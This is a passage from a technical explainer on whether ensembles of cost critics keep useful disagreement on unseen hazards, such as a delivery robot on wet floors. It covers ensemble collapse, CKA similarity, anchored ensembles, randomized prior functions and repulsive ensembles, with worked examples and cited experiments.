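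The result applies to networks that learn from many related problems. For a linear model trained on one fixed set of data, Young proves that members still differ wherever the data leave their weights undetermined, by an amount proportional to the scale of the starting weights. Critics trained on one building's recordings are closer to this second case, so if they become alike, something else must be the cause.

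### How agreement reaches unfamiliar states

When repeated updates make critics agree on familiar states, they can also make them agree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the critics' inputs include g, the floor's glare relative to the average dry floor. On dry floors, g has a standard deviation of 0.03 because some tiles are more polished than others. On a wet floor, g is 0.5. The critics' initial weights for g have a standard deviation of 0.2, so their initial predictions for the wet floor have a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

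Now train all the members on the same batches, towards a shared target y. Each update changes member m's weight for glare by

change in w_m = η g (y − Q_m)

where η is the learning rate. Subtracting one member's update from another's cancels y, so the members grow alike at a rate that does not depend on whether the target is correct. If glare varies independently of the other inputs and η is 0.01, each update multiplies the differences in the weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.03², or 0.999991, on average.

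| Updates | Spread on wet floor, shared target | Spread on wet floor, independent targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 500,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |

After 500,000 updates with a shared target, the critics have all learned the effect of faint glare from polished tiles and extended it to wet floors. If the polished tiles were harmless, the critics agree that a wet floor is harmless too. Their agreement is justified when the glare, g, is 0.03, but not when it is 0.5.

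Members become alike more slowly with independent targets because each member's target contains γ times its own estimate for the next state. If γ is 0.99 and the glare stays the same from one step to the next, a member's target keeps 99% of its deviation, so the differences shrink a hundred times more slowly. The advantage is smaller when the glare changes quickly.

Giving each member its own batches may not do much to keep the members different. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that changing the order of the training data as well as the starting weights raised the spread by only about 4%. The policy can make matters worse because, as the robot learns to avoid collisions, harmless steps gradually replace the old collisions in its limited memory, and the critics train repeatedly on nearly identical zero-cost transitions.

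Designers can also lose disagreement by copying one partly trained critic and training the copies separately, which is cheaper than starting each one afresh. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with small language models and fitted the rule

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first 10% of training costs about 31% of the spread, and sharing the first half costs about 63%.

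Longer training does not always remove disagreement. In the same experiments, the spread between separately trained models changed little with more training text after an initial phase. But the added text was new, whereas critics may reuse the same stored transitions many times. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained 100 heads on one shared trunk for at least 250 passes through a standard set of photographs, and the heads' disagreement fell almost to zero. This did not happen in all their experiments, and the shared trunk and a small weight decay may both have contributed to the drop.

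These results do not show that agreement spread to inputs where it was unjustified. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* provides more direct evidence. In that study, separately initialised members still agreed when the inputs changed and errors grew. Combining them improved the log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by less than 3%.

### A score for similarity

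Studies of collapse in reinforcement learning often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two networks are. The researcher shows both networks the same n inputs and records the activations of one layer in each. For each network, a table then lists how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables, the score is

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

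To calculate HSIC, the researcher centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by (n − 1)². The score is 1 if the two networks group the inputs the same way and 0 if their groupings are unrelated.

The usual version of CKA measures similarity between activations by their dot product. For a critic's single output, this makes CKA the squared correlation between two critics' predictions, so it is easy to see which differences it misses. In this example, the critics predict the collision risk in four states.

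| Critic | Predicted risks (%) | CKA with critic A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| B | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1 |
| C | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1 |
| D | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

With a risk limit of 5%, critics B and C reject every state that A accepts, and D ranks the states in the opposite order, yet all the CKA scores are perfect. CKA can also be too low. Two critics that predict a risk of about 0.1% everywhere, with tiny unrelated fluctuations, have a CKA near 0 even though their predictions are practically the same. Cost critics trained on mostly harmless data are likely to produce such predictions.

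A high CKA also doesn't imply that critics make the same errors. Suppose true risks vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and two critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their predictions have a correlation of 0.96 and a CKA of 0.92 because both are close to the true risks.

### Collapse in games and simulated robots

*Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) examines two methods that train reward critics on shared targets. MaxminDQN uses the lowest of the members' estimates, and EnsembleDQN uses their mean. On three simple video games, the output layers of two networks usually had a CKA similarity above 96% after training, although each network learned from its own batches.

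In one run of MaxminDQN on the game Catcher, the score was relatively high at two points when the networks' CKA similarity was low, and lowest at two points when it was high. Four points from one run can't establish that similarity caused the poor scores. In a simpler test, two networks of different sizes learned a sine wave from fixed labels, and the CKA similarity of their outputs rose from 0% to 98%, as it should when both networks learn the right answer.

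To keep the members different, Sheikh and Bölöni subtracted a measure of inequality from each member's training loss:

loss of member i = average of (Q_i − y)² − λ × inequality of ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N

Here ℓ_i is the overall size (the norm) of member i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the term. They tried five measures, four of them taken from research on income inequality, including the Gini coefficient. For two members, the Gini coefficient is 0 if their norms are both 10, and 0.25 if their norms are 5 and 15.

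The regularizer reduced the CKA of the outputs to around 90%. The best version for each game at least doubled the return on Pixelcopter and raised it by at least 50% on Asterix, with five training runs per setting. But networks with different norms can still make the same predictions. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the norm but not the predictions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the size of the weights rather than from diversity.

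On two of the games, the unregularized methods also performed about as well when all networks had the same starting weights as when they had different ones. This suggests that different starting weights contributed little to the methods' performance.

Sheikh, Frisbee and Phielipp (2022), in *DNS*, looked for collapse in REDQ, which trains ten reward critics on a shared target. On three simulated movement tasks, the critics' estimates became almost identical after about fifteen training steps and remained so at the end. The researchers concluded that training all ten at every step was wasteful.

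DNS measures the CKA between every pair of critics on each batch, then picks a small subset to train, favouring critics that differ. When the subset has two critics, the probability of picking a pair is proportional to 1 − CKA², so a pair with a CKA of 0.90 is almost five times as likely to be picked as a pair with a CKA of 0.98.

DNS used less than half of REDQ's computation for weight updates and matched or exceeded its average return on four tasks. On simulated walking, DNS scored 2,802, compared with 2,414 for training all ten critics and 1,946 for training a random subset. However, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1,200 points, and most subset sizes did worse than REDQ on two of the tasks. The results are better evidence that DNS saves computation than that it keeps the critics diverse, because the chosen critics still learn from one target.

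Neither study measured disagreement on states outside the agents' experience. The near-identical estimates could therefore be justified convergence, collapse or some of both.

### Does disagreement shrink as networks grow?

Larger critics may disagree less with one another even without longer training. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, reported that disagreement collapsed in large models, sometimes even with little training data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the effect with ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing and house numbers.

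Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network may act as an ensemble internally, because it combines the outputs of many units. Comparing several wide networks would then be like comparing several averages. If each member of an ensemble is the average of M independent networks, the spread between members falls by a factor of √M, so averaging groups of twelve leaves 29% of the original spread. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and averaged each group, larger groups disagreed less with one another and were worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

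If so, the missing disagreement should still be present inside each network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which rows and columns of its weight tables each should keep. The procedure rewarded selections that differed from each other and still fitted the training data. Together, the smaller networks recovered most of the disagreement of a real ensemble, but they were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's confidence was. Because the procedure rewarded differences, it may also have created some of the disagreement it found. Kirsch calls the results consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

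Kirsch's method gave mixed results on large pretrained image models. These models normally average information from different parts of an image before making a prediction. Kirsch removed that step and treated the parts as ensemble members. In the ResNet models tested, disagreement among these members was a better overall guide to which predictions were likely to be wrong than the original model's confidence, but the ensemble's probabilities were less reliable.

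Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for networks whose hidden units are random and fixed, so that only the last layer learns. With more units than training examples, the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide one. The spread therefore measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider. If the units' outputs follow a normal distribution, the variance between members is

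variance at x = r(x)² × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of units, N is the number of training examples, r(x) grows as x becomes less like the training data, and ‖h‖ measures the size of the function that the infinitely wide network learns. With 1,000 examples, going from 2,001 units to 11,001 cuts the spread to about a third at every input. Its ranking of inputs stays the same, which may help explain why Kirsch's wider digit networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images even as their disagreement shrank. But a robot that compares the mean plus two spreads with a fixed limit would become less cautious. If all recorded costs are zero, ‖h‖ is zero, and so is the spread everywhere.

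Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function from the same data. This happens under the kernel formula for trained predictions only if the networks' untrained outputs are zero, as in Dern and colleagues' model. Otherwise, each member keeps the part of its starting output that training has not corrected, so the amount of disagreement an ensemble of wide critics loses depends on how its members were initialised.

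As a partial counterargument, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the spread among language models with the error that remains after combining them, which the members share. In one series, making the models ten times larger reduced the spread to 63% of its previous value and the shared error to 47%. The spread therefore accounted for a growing fraction of the total error, as it did in all six series, although the size of the trend depends on an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The spread was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas. A shrinking spread alone therefore does not show that an ensemble has become overconfident, and the designer has to measure the errors as well.

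### Testing with a known hazard

Nobody can measure critics' errors on a hazard that nobody has thought of. But engineers can choose a known hazard, keep it out of training and see how the critics respond. For the delivery robot, they could use steep ramps in a simulator:

1. Remove every transition that involves a ramp from the data used to train the critics and any shared encoder, and from the data used to choose settings such as the multiple of the spread.
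2. Collect three sets of test states from separate runs: ordinary dry floors, ramps, and harmless novelties such as a carpet in a new colour.
3. Save the critics and the policy at regular intervals during training, and record the spread on each set every time.
4. Estimate the true cost of each test state and action by simulating many runs with the policy saved at that point. Do this twice, independently, so that random noise in the outcomes does not look like a shared error.
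5. Calculate the error correlation ρ between members separately for dry floors and ramps, along with each member's average error.
6. Among the ramp states whose true cost exceeds the limit, count those on which every member predicts a cost within the limit. Their share is the joint miss rate.
7. Repeat the test with new starting weights and other hazards.

The joint miss rate is also how often the maximum of the members' predictions fails to flag a dangerous state. Suppose there are 200 dangerous ramp states and each of five critics misses 40% of them. If the misses were independent, all five critics would miss about 1% of the states, or two. If all five instead miss the same 60 states, the joint miss rate is 30%, and the ensemble protects only a little better than a single critic.

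Engineers need this figure as well as ρ because a correlation does not measure average error. If every critic underestimates every ramp by 20 percentage points and the rest of their errors are independent, ρ is 0 but the critics may still miss most ramps together. The engineers should also count how often the robot's actual rule, such as the mean plus two spreads, approves a dangerous action, and use the harmless novelties to check whether the rule blocks too many safe ones.

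If the spread falls on dry floors, the other results can be read as follows.

| Spread on ramps | Joint misses on ramps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Few | Justified convergence on dry floors only |
| Falls | Few | The critics have generalised correctly to ramps |
| Falls | Many | Collapse onto a shared error |
| Stays high | Many | The critics disagree, but all underestimate the danger |

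The spread alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third. Five critics that estimate the risk on a ramp at 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% have the same spread as five that estimate it at 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44%. If the true risk is 42% and the limit is 5%, a robot using the first ensemble goes down the ramp, while one using the second stops.

A designer can also raise the spread without making the critics safer, for example by adding a term that pushes members apart or setting a minimum spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded their language models for disagreeing, and the spread rose at every model size. But the individual models became less accurate, which cancelled most of the benefit. An ensemble should therefore pass only if its joint miss rate and the failure rate of its decision rule are below limits the engineers set in advance.

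Small tests can make an ensemble look safer than it is. If the critics have no joint misses on 30 independent dangerous states, the true joint miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such states with no joint misses. Even then, a test on ramps measures the rate only for ramps. Critics trained without ramps may flag one as dangerous because it resembles a staircase in their training data, yet all miss a wet floor because nothing in that data resembles it.

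## Can anchors and randomized priors keep members apart?

Anchored ensembles and randomized prior functions both give each critic a random component that training removes only where the data require it. Critics trained only on dry floors can therefore still disagree about wet ones. But this disagreement is random and the designer chooses its size, so it can show that a floor is unfamiliar but not whether it is dangerous.

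### A weight that dry floors never change

The critic in the earlier example has two weights, w₁ for speed and w₂ for wetness. Wetness is zero on every training floor, so weight decay shrinks w₂ to zero in every ensemble member and removes their disagreement about wet floors.

Suppose the engineers instead pull each member's weights towards that member's own random values, called anchors. They draw the anchors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then keep them fixed. The dry-floor data still determine w₁, so the members agree about speed. The data don't constrain w₂, so each member's w₂ settles at its anchor.

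If the five anchors for w₂ are −4, −1, −1, 3 and 3 percentage points of risk per unit of wetness, a wetness of 2 changes the members' predictions by −8, −2, −2, 6 and 6 points. The spread is 2 × 3 = 6 points, whereas weight decay would have left none. The mean plus two spreads is 12 points above the dry-floor estimate, so a robot with a limit of 5 points stops.

### The anchored loss

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, train each member m to minimize

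loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q_m(xᵢ))² + (1/N) Σⱼ Γⱼ (θⱼ − anchorⱼ)²

Γⱼ = σ² / σ²_prior,j

Here N is the number of training examples, θⱼ is the member's jth weight, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and σ²_prior,j is the variance of the designer's prior for that weight. The prior is the distribution of values the designer considers plausible before seeing any data.

The ratio Γ follows from Bayes' rule. If the noise and the prior are both normal, the negative log probability of a set of weights, given the data, is (apart from a constant)

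Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q(xᵢ))² / 2σ² + Σⱼ (θⱼ − prior meanⱼ)² / 2σ²_prior,j

Multiplying this by 2σ²/N gives the loss above, except that the loss above replaces the prior mean with each member's own anchor. Noisier labels strengthen the pull towards the anchors, and a wider prior weakens it. If the label noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 3, Γ is 1.

### When the members are samples from the posterior

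The Bayesian posterior is the distribution over weights that results from combining the prior with the data. If anchored members were samples from it, their spread would measure exactly the uncertainty that the data leave. Pearce and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming that the prior and the information from the data both follow normal distributions.

Consider a single weight with prior variance P, and let L be the variance of the estimate that the data alone would give. The members are exact samples if the designer draws their anchors with variance P + P²/L. But nobody knows L for a neural network in advance, so the practical method draws anchors from the prior itself, with variance P. The members then have the right mean but vary too little:

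posterior variance = PL/(P + L)

members' variance = posterior variance × L/(P + L)

The table shows the resulting standard deviations when the prior's is 3.

| Standard deviation of the data's own estimate | Posterior | Anchored members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| No information | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The members' spread is far too narrow for a weight that the data determine well, but exactly right for a weight about which the data contain no information. Pearce and colleagues call weights of the second kind extrapolation parameters, because they matter only for new inputs. Examples include the wetness weight and, in a network that reads handwritten digits, the weights attached to corner pixels that are blank in every training image. Deep networks also contain hidden units that are inactive on all the training data, and the weights leading out of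 them behave the same way.

The members are also exact samples when weights are perfectly correlated, so that a change in one can fully compensate for a change in another. Suppose the robot measures its speed from its wheels and its camera, and the two readings always match on dry floors. Data from dry floors then determine only the sum of the two weights, and the anchors determine the difference. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the readings differ and the members' predictions spread apart. With anchors of standard deviation 3, each metre per second of difference between the readings adds about 2.1 points of spread.

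Real networks mix these cases. Pearce and colleagues found that anchored ensembles came closer to exact Bayesian inference on a dataset of house prices as the researchers added members and widened the networks, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

Delaunoy and Louppe (2022), in *SAE*, compared anchored ensembles with a much slower and more accurate sampling method. On one standard set of photographs, 100 anchored networks chose the same most likely class as the sampling method 86.2% of the time, barely more than the 84.9% for ten. They also trained networks in chains, starting each network from the previous one's solution with a slightly different anchor. This produced 4,510 networks with the same amount of computation and raised agreement to 90.3%. On a regression task with a gap in the training data, which is closer to the robot's problem, the 100 separately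 trained networks did slightly better than the chains.

### Adding a fixed random function

Instead of pulling on the weights, Osband and colleagues change the prediction:

Q_m = f_m + βp_m

The function p_m is the randomized prior, f_m is a trainable network, and β sets the size of the prior's contribution. To train member m, the designer:

1. draws a random function p_m, usually an untrained network, and never changes it;
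2. makes a noisy copy of the data, by adding random noise to the labels or by resampling;
3. starts f_m from ordinary random weights;
4. adjusts f_m alone until the sum f_m + βp_m fits the noisy copy.

In the two-weight example, p_m has a random weight for speed and another for wetness. Training on dry floors teaches f_m to cancel the random effect of speed, but not that of wetness. Weight decay on f_m doesn't remove the wetness effect either, because it doesn't change p_m. If the wetness weights of βp_m have a standard deviation of 3, the spread at a wetness of 2 is again 6 points.

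With bootstrapped targets, the prior appears twice. For a cost critic, the loss on each transition is

[c + γ(f̄_m + βp_m)(s′, a′) − (f_m + βp_m)(s, a)]²

where f̄_m is the lagged copy of f_m in the member's own target network. Leaving the prior out of the target would bias the critic. Suppose that the next state is harmless and that βp_m adds 3 points there, so f_m has learned −3. The sum is correctly 0, but a target built from f_m alone would be −3γ, and the critic would learn that the earlier state is safer than harmless.

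A small regression test in the same paper resembles the robot's data, in which nearly every cost is zero. The training set was eleven points on a line, ten of them labeled zero. The members of a plain ensemble barely disagreed anywhere. With resampling, they disagreed beyond the one nonzero label but hardly at all on the other side, where every label was zero. Osband and colleagues note that either anchoring or adding a prior function fixes this.

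### Equivalent for linear models, different for deep networks

For linear models, the two methods give the same result. Let Q(x) = θ·x, let ỹᵢ be label yᵢ plus fresh noise of variance σ², and let θ̃ be a random draw from a normal prior with variance σ²_prior for every weight. Lemma 3 of Osband and colleagues states that each of these procedures produces an exact sample from the posterior:

anchored: minimize Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/σ²_prior) ‖θ − θ̃‖² over θ

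randomized prior: minimize Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − (θ̃ + θ)·xᵢ)² + (σ²/σ²_prior) ‖θ‖² over θ, then add θ̃

The two procedures agree. Let φ = θ̃ + θ be the total weights in the second procedure. Then θ = φ − θ̃, and substituting this into the second problem gives the first, with φ in place of θ. The noise in the labels adds the variation that the anchored members in the table above lacked. Without it, the members disagree by the right amount about wetness but too little about anything the data partly determine.

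The substitution works because adding two linear functions is the same as adding their weights. This isn't true of deep networks, so the two methods can behave differently in them. Osband and colleagues suggest that pulling an enormous number of weights toward anchors is a poor way to control one output. Very different weights can give the same predictions, so distance from the anchor weights is a weak measure of distance from the anchor function. An added function changes the output directly.

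If a deep network's starting weights also serve as its anchors, their size is restricted by the need to make training work well, but representing the designer's uncertainty may require much larger weights. A separate prior function avoids this conflict because it can be as large as the designer likes. Pearce and colleagues instead started each network away from its anchors and found that this improved their results.

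### Three tests of exploration

Osband and colleagues designed the prior function for exploration, where an agent has to find rewards it has never seen. At the start of each run, their agent picks one member at random and follows that member's estimates until the run ends. If that member overrates an unvisited region, the agent goes there and observes the actual rewards.

The main test was a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, falls one row per step and chooses to move left or right. Each move right brings a penalty of 0.01/N, and the only reward, of 1, is at the far right. The best policy moves right every time and receives a total of 0.99, while every other policy receives zero or less. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly from cell to cell. An agent that explores by acting randomly needs on the order of 2ᴺ runs, or about a billion billion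 for N = 60.

Agents with 20 ensemble members and added prior functions learned the task on grids up to size N = 60, and the number of runs they needed grew roughly with the cube of N. A resampled ensemble without priors did not scale to the large grids, and neither did one whose weights were pulled towards their starting values. Tuning the strength of the pull made little difference. Adding more members with prior functions improved results, but the benefit soon levelled off.

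The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of prior functions. Osband and colleagues also tuned the size of the prior and chose a β of 10, whereas the anchors were the ordinary starting weights. The small size of those anchors could explain some of the gap.

In the second test, a cart had to swing up a hanging pole. The agent received a reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and near the centre, and it was penalized for moving the cart. Only the agent with prior functions learned to do it. The others, including a leading method for continuous control, never earned a positive reward. The third test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. The members shared their image-processing layers to save computation, and the size of the prior was again critical to how well the agent explored.

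These experiments test exploration, and using the same disagreement for caution is harder. An explorer needs only one member that overrates a new state, and visiting the state then corrects the mistake. A cautious robot avoids the state, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate. If it enters because every member's cost estimate is too low, it may discover the error by colliding. The results show that prior functions can keep members' estimates apart in unvisited states and carry that disagreement back over many steps, but not that the disagreement is large enough to cover the error in a cost estimate. Researchers have since tried randomized priors for caution in simulated driving.

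### Tests of anchoring

Anchoring has mostly been tested on prediction rather than control. Pearce and colleagues compared five anchored networks with published results for plain ensembles on ten regression datasets, using a score that penalizes confident errors. Anchoring did clearly better on the three datasets with the least noise. The plain ensembles did as well or better on most of the noisier ones, helped by an extra output that estimated the noise. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar inputs.

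A second experiment did use unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained ensembles of five networks to recognise items of clothing, then showed them other images and counted how often each ensemble gave one class a probability of at least 90%.

| Images | No regularization | Pulled towards zero | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| "Edge" images | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
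| Distorted images | 36.4% | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| Photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

The anchored ensemble was the least confident on every kind of image except the "edge" images, which were closest to the training data. On those, it was slightly more confident than an ensemble with ordinary weight decay. This exception matters for the robot because a wet corridor looks much more like a dry corridor than like noise.

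The evidence from reinforcement learning is thin. In the same paper, five anchored critics learned to make a robot arm push a cube to a goal. After 40,000 runs, their estimates varied widely for a goal position they had never encountered, but the researchers show only one such case. In another test, the networks predicted how a cart and pole would move, and a planner used the predictions to swing the pole up. All the ensembles did about equally well when the researchers added little noise to the motion. With more noise, every method did worse, but the anchored ensemble declined the least.

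An earlier workshop paper, *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018), had less encouraging results. The researchers trained ten critics on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The critics' estimates stayed far apart, as intended, in a state that the agent was unlikely to visit, but the agent learned no better than one with an ordinary ensemble. The researchers suggest that protection against overfitting may not help in a task without noise.

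*Which Model to Trust* (Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi, 2021) compared anchored ensembles with four other kinds of model on six control tasks, using each to predict the next state for the same planner. Concrete dropout, a single network that randomly switches off some of its units and learns how often to do so, consistently gave the best results. That network also had an output for noise, which the ensembles lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of anchoring. The paper also judged models by the rewards they led to, and a model can lead to high rewards without giving good warnings.

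### How large should the prior be?

The data cannot determine β, because its effect is greatest where there are no data. On the pole task, Osband and colleagues found that a small β made the agent settle for keeping still, while training took longer to cancel the effect of a large one. They could choose between values by comparing the agents' scores, but a safety engineer has no such score for wet floors. Ghorbanian and colleagues also criticize the method for depending on a critical setting that designers choose by trial and error.

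The earlier case with one training input shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that the learned cost on a dry floor is zero, and that the correlation between the prior's values on that floor and a new one equals the floors' similarity, c. If β is the prior's standard deviation in percentage points, the spread on the new floor is β√(1 − c²). A robot that stops when the mean plus two spreads exceeds 5 points will stop when the spread exceeds 2.5. With a β of 3, it stops only if the similarity is below 0.55. With a β of 10 the threshold is 0.97, and with a β of 30 it is 0.997. The robot with a β of 3 may drive onto wet tiles, and the one with a β of 30 may refuse a dry floor with a new pattern.

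Anchors raise the same problem, because their standard deviation also has to be chosen. They can lose their effect if the training data contain even a trace of the new feature, like the faint glare of polished tiles in the earlier example. If the wetness reading on dry floors has a standard deviation of 0.03, 100,000 examples with a label noise of 3 points reduce the members' spread at a wetness of 2 from 6 points to 0.07. The exact posterior would have a spread of only 0.6, so most of the reduction comes from the data rather than from the method's tendency to underestimate variance.

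### When the trained network cancels the prior

Training only on dry floors can cancel a prior function's effect on a wet floor. To fit the dry-floor data, f_m has to learn the negative of βp_m on those floors. What it learns carries over to similar inputs, so it may cancel the prior on the wet floor too.

In the case with one training input, let c be the fraction of a correction that carries over from the dry floor to the wet one, and let r be the correlation between the prior's values on the two floors. If f_m starts near zero, the member keeps β(p(wet) − c p(dry)), which has a standard deviation of

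β√(1 − 2cr + c²)

When c is 0.9, 10% of the prior's spread remains if r is 1, 44% if r is 0.9 and 95% if r is 0.5. More of the spread therefore remains when the prior varies more rapidly between floors than the trained network does. Giving p_m and f_m the same architecture, as designers often do, does little to ensure this. But if the prior varies too rapidly, f_m may not fully cancel it even on familiar floors, and every dry corridor then looks uncertain.

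### Random disagreement and real danger

The random wetness weights are unrelated to how slippery water is. A harmless new carpet that shifts an unused feature by the same amount would produce the same 6 points of spread. If the true risk on the wet floor is 45%, a cautious estimate of 12% is still far too low, and it stops the robot only because the limit is below 12%.

With few members, even that depends partly on luck. Suppose five critics draw their wetness weights with a standard deviation of 3, and their dry-floor estimate is zero. In about 9% of such ensembles, the mean plus two spreads at a wetness of 2 is below 5 points, because the draws were mostly negative or close together. The engineers draw the weights only once, so an unlucky ensemble fails on every floor with that wetness reading, rather than on 9% of wet floors. Adding members helps here because their wetness weights are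 independent. With twenty members, the share of unlucky ensembles drops well below 1%.

Engineers who know something about the hazard can choose better anchors than random draws provide. Ghorbanian and colleagues argue that a prior which treats all the weights alike cannot express such knowledge. They draw sample functions with the properties they expect, such as an output that tends to rise with the input, and train a network to imitate each one. They then use the weights of these networks as a guide to what the anchors should look like. In their tests with 100 networks per prior, capturing the correlations between weights mattered more than the exact shape of each weight's distribution.

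For the robot, the engineers could draw functions in which risk rises by about 10 points per unit of wetness, give or take 3. Before seeing any wet floor, the critics would then predict about 20 points of extra risk at a wetness of 2, with a spread of 6. Their warning would reflect how dangerous wet floors are as well as how unfamiliar. But the engineers would have to think of water first, and if they did, they might also collect data on some wet floors.

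### Priors that keep their spread between clusters

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues reported that the usual choice of prior, an untrained ReLU network, can fail in the gaps between groups of training data. They used epistemic neural networks, a general framework that includes ensembles with prior functions. Such a network takes an extra input, the epistemic index z, and each value of z gives a different plausible function:

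Q(x, z) = f(x, z) + g(x, z)

Here g is the fixed prior. If z can take ten values, the network amounts to an ensemble of ten.

The first test used a wavy curve with training data in three tight clusters. Both an ordinary ensemble and one with ReLU priors became confident but inaccurate between the clusters. The random ReLU priors were almost straight lines over the range of the data. Two points determine a line, so a network that cancels such a prior at two clusters can easily cancel it everywhere between them.

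Their alternative specifies how the prior function should behave instead of how its weights should be distributed. They chose the correlation between its values at two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the prior varies. A randomized Fourier network draws functions with approximately the prior's correlation by adding up about a thousand cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets. For a new input halfway between two training points that are 2 units apart, exact Bayesian inference with this prior keeps 17% of the original spread if ℓ is 2, 59% if ℓ is 1 and 98% if ℓ is 0.5. In the experiment with three clusters, the Fourier prior kept its uncertainty in the gaps, and this uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

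The researchers then removed the middle third of each of eight standard regression datasets along one input variable. The first column below gives the chance that a removed input with a large prediction error has a higher spread than a familiar input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second gives the correlation between spread and error. Both are averages over the eight datasets.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
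|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The Fourier prior was the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the plain resampled ensemble was the best at ranking errors. This may be because the researchers trained the priors' spread without labels, so it could reflect only how far an input lay from the data, while the resampled networks learned from the labels and could also disagree where the function was hard to learn. A safety margin needs to do both tasks well, and no method in the test was best at both.

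### Learning values with a prior

In value learning, Diaz-Bone and colleagues keep the random prior out of the mean estimate by learning the mean separately from the members' deviations. On the pole task, members trained the ordinary way disagreed by nearly the same amount in states the policy often visited and states it hardly ever reached. With separate training, disagreement fell in the familiar states and stayed high in the rare ones. Both versions still predicted values poorly in some of the rare states, so separate training made disagreement a better warning but did not make the estimates there reliable.

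On a simulated running robot, the separate version improved detection of unfamiliar states and correlation with error, but only when ℓ was at least 2.5. Ordinary training badly overestimated future reward when ℓ was small, because a small ℓ makes the prior vary rapidly, which adds more noise to the targets.

The choice of ℓ also affected exploration. Agents explored a spiral maze best with an ℓ of 1, the smallest value tried, while the simulated runner explored best with 7.5, the largest. In a grid task similar to that of Osband and colleagues, ℓ made almost no difference. Each cell in the grid has its own input, which is zero until the agent visits the cell, so almost any random prior remains intact in unvisited cells. Success on such grids is therefore weak evidence that a prior will work on inputs that vary continuously. In tests by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, agents with ordinary ReLU priors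 explored the maze well but gained little on the other two tasks.

The researchers chose ℓ for each task by comparing how well agents explored with different values. A robot that must avoid accidents cannot safely do this. Their tests also used compact measurements such as positions and speeds, for which distance is a sensible measure of similarity. They expect the simple smoothness assumption to become limiting for higher-dimensional inputs or learned features, and they leave images to future work. In a camera image, a change in lighting can alter far more pixels than a thin film of water on the floor, so a prior based on the distance between images could make ensemble members disagree more about the lighting than about the water.

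## Does pushing members apart help on unseen states?

Anchors and random priors preserve disagreement from before training. A repulsive ensemble instead creates disagreement during training, using an extra term that pushes members apart. This can make critics disagree about unseen states such as wet floors, but only if the push affects their predictions for those states.

### A pull towards the data and a push apart

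D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together. At each step, member i's weights change by

change in w_i = ε × [∇ log p(w_i | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σⱼ k(w_i, w_j)]

where ε is the step size and both gradients are with respect to w_i. The first term is a pull towards weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. An ordinary ensemble with weight decay has only this term. The second term is the push. Its kernel, k, measures how similar two members are. The gradient of k points towards greater similarity, so the minus sign moves the members apart. With a Gaussian kernel,

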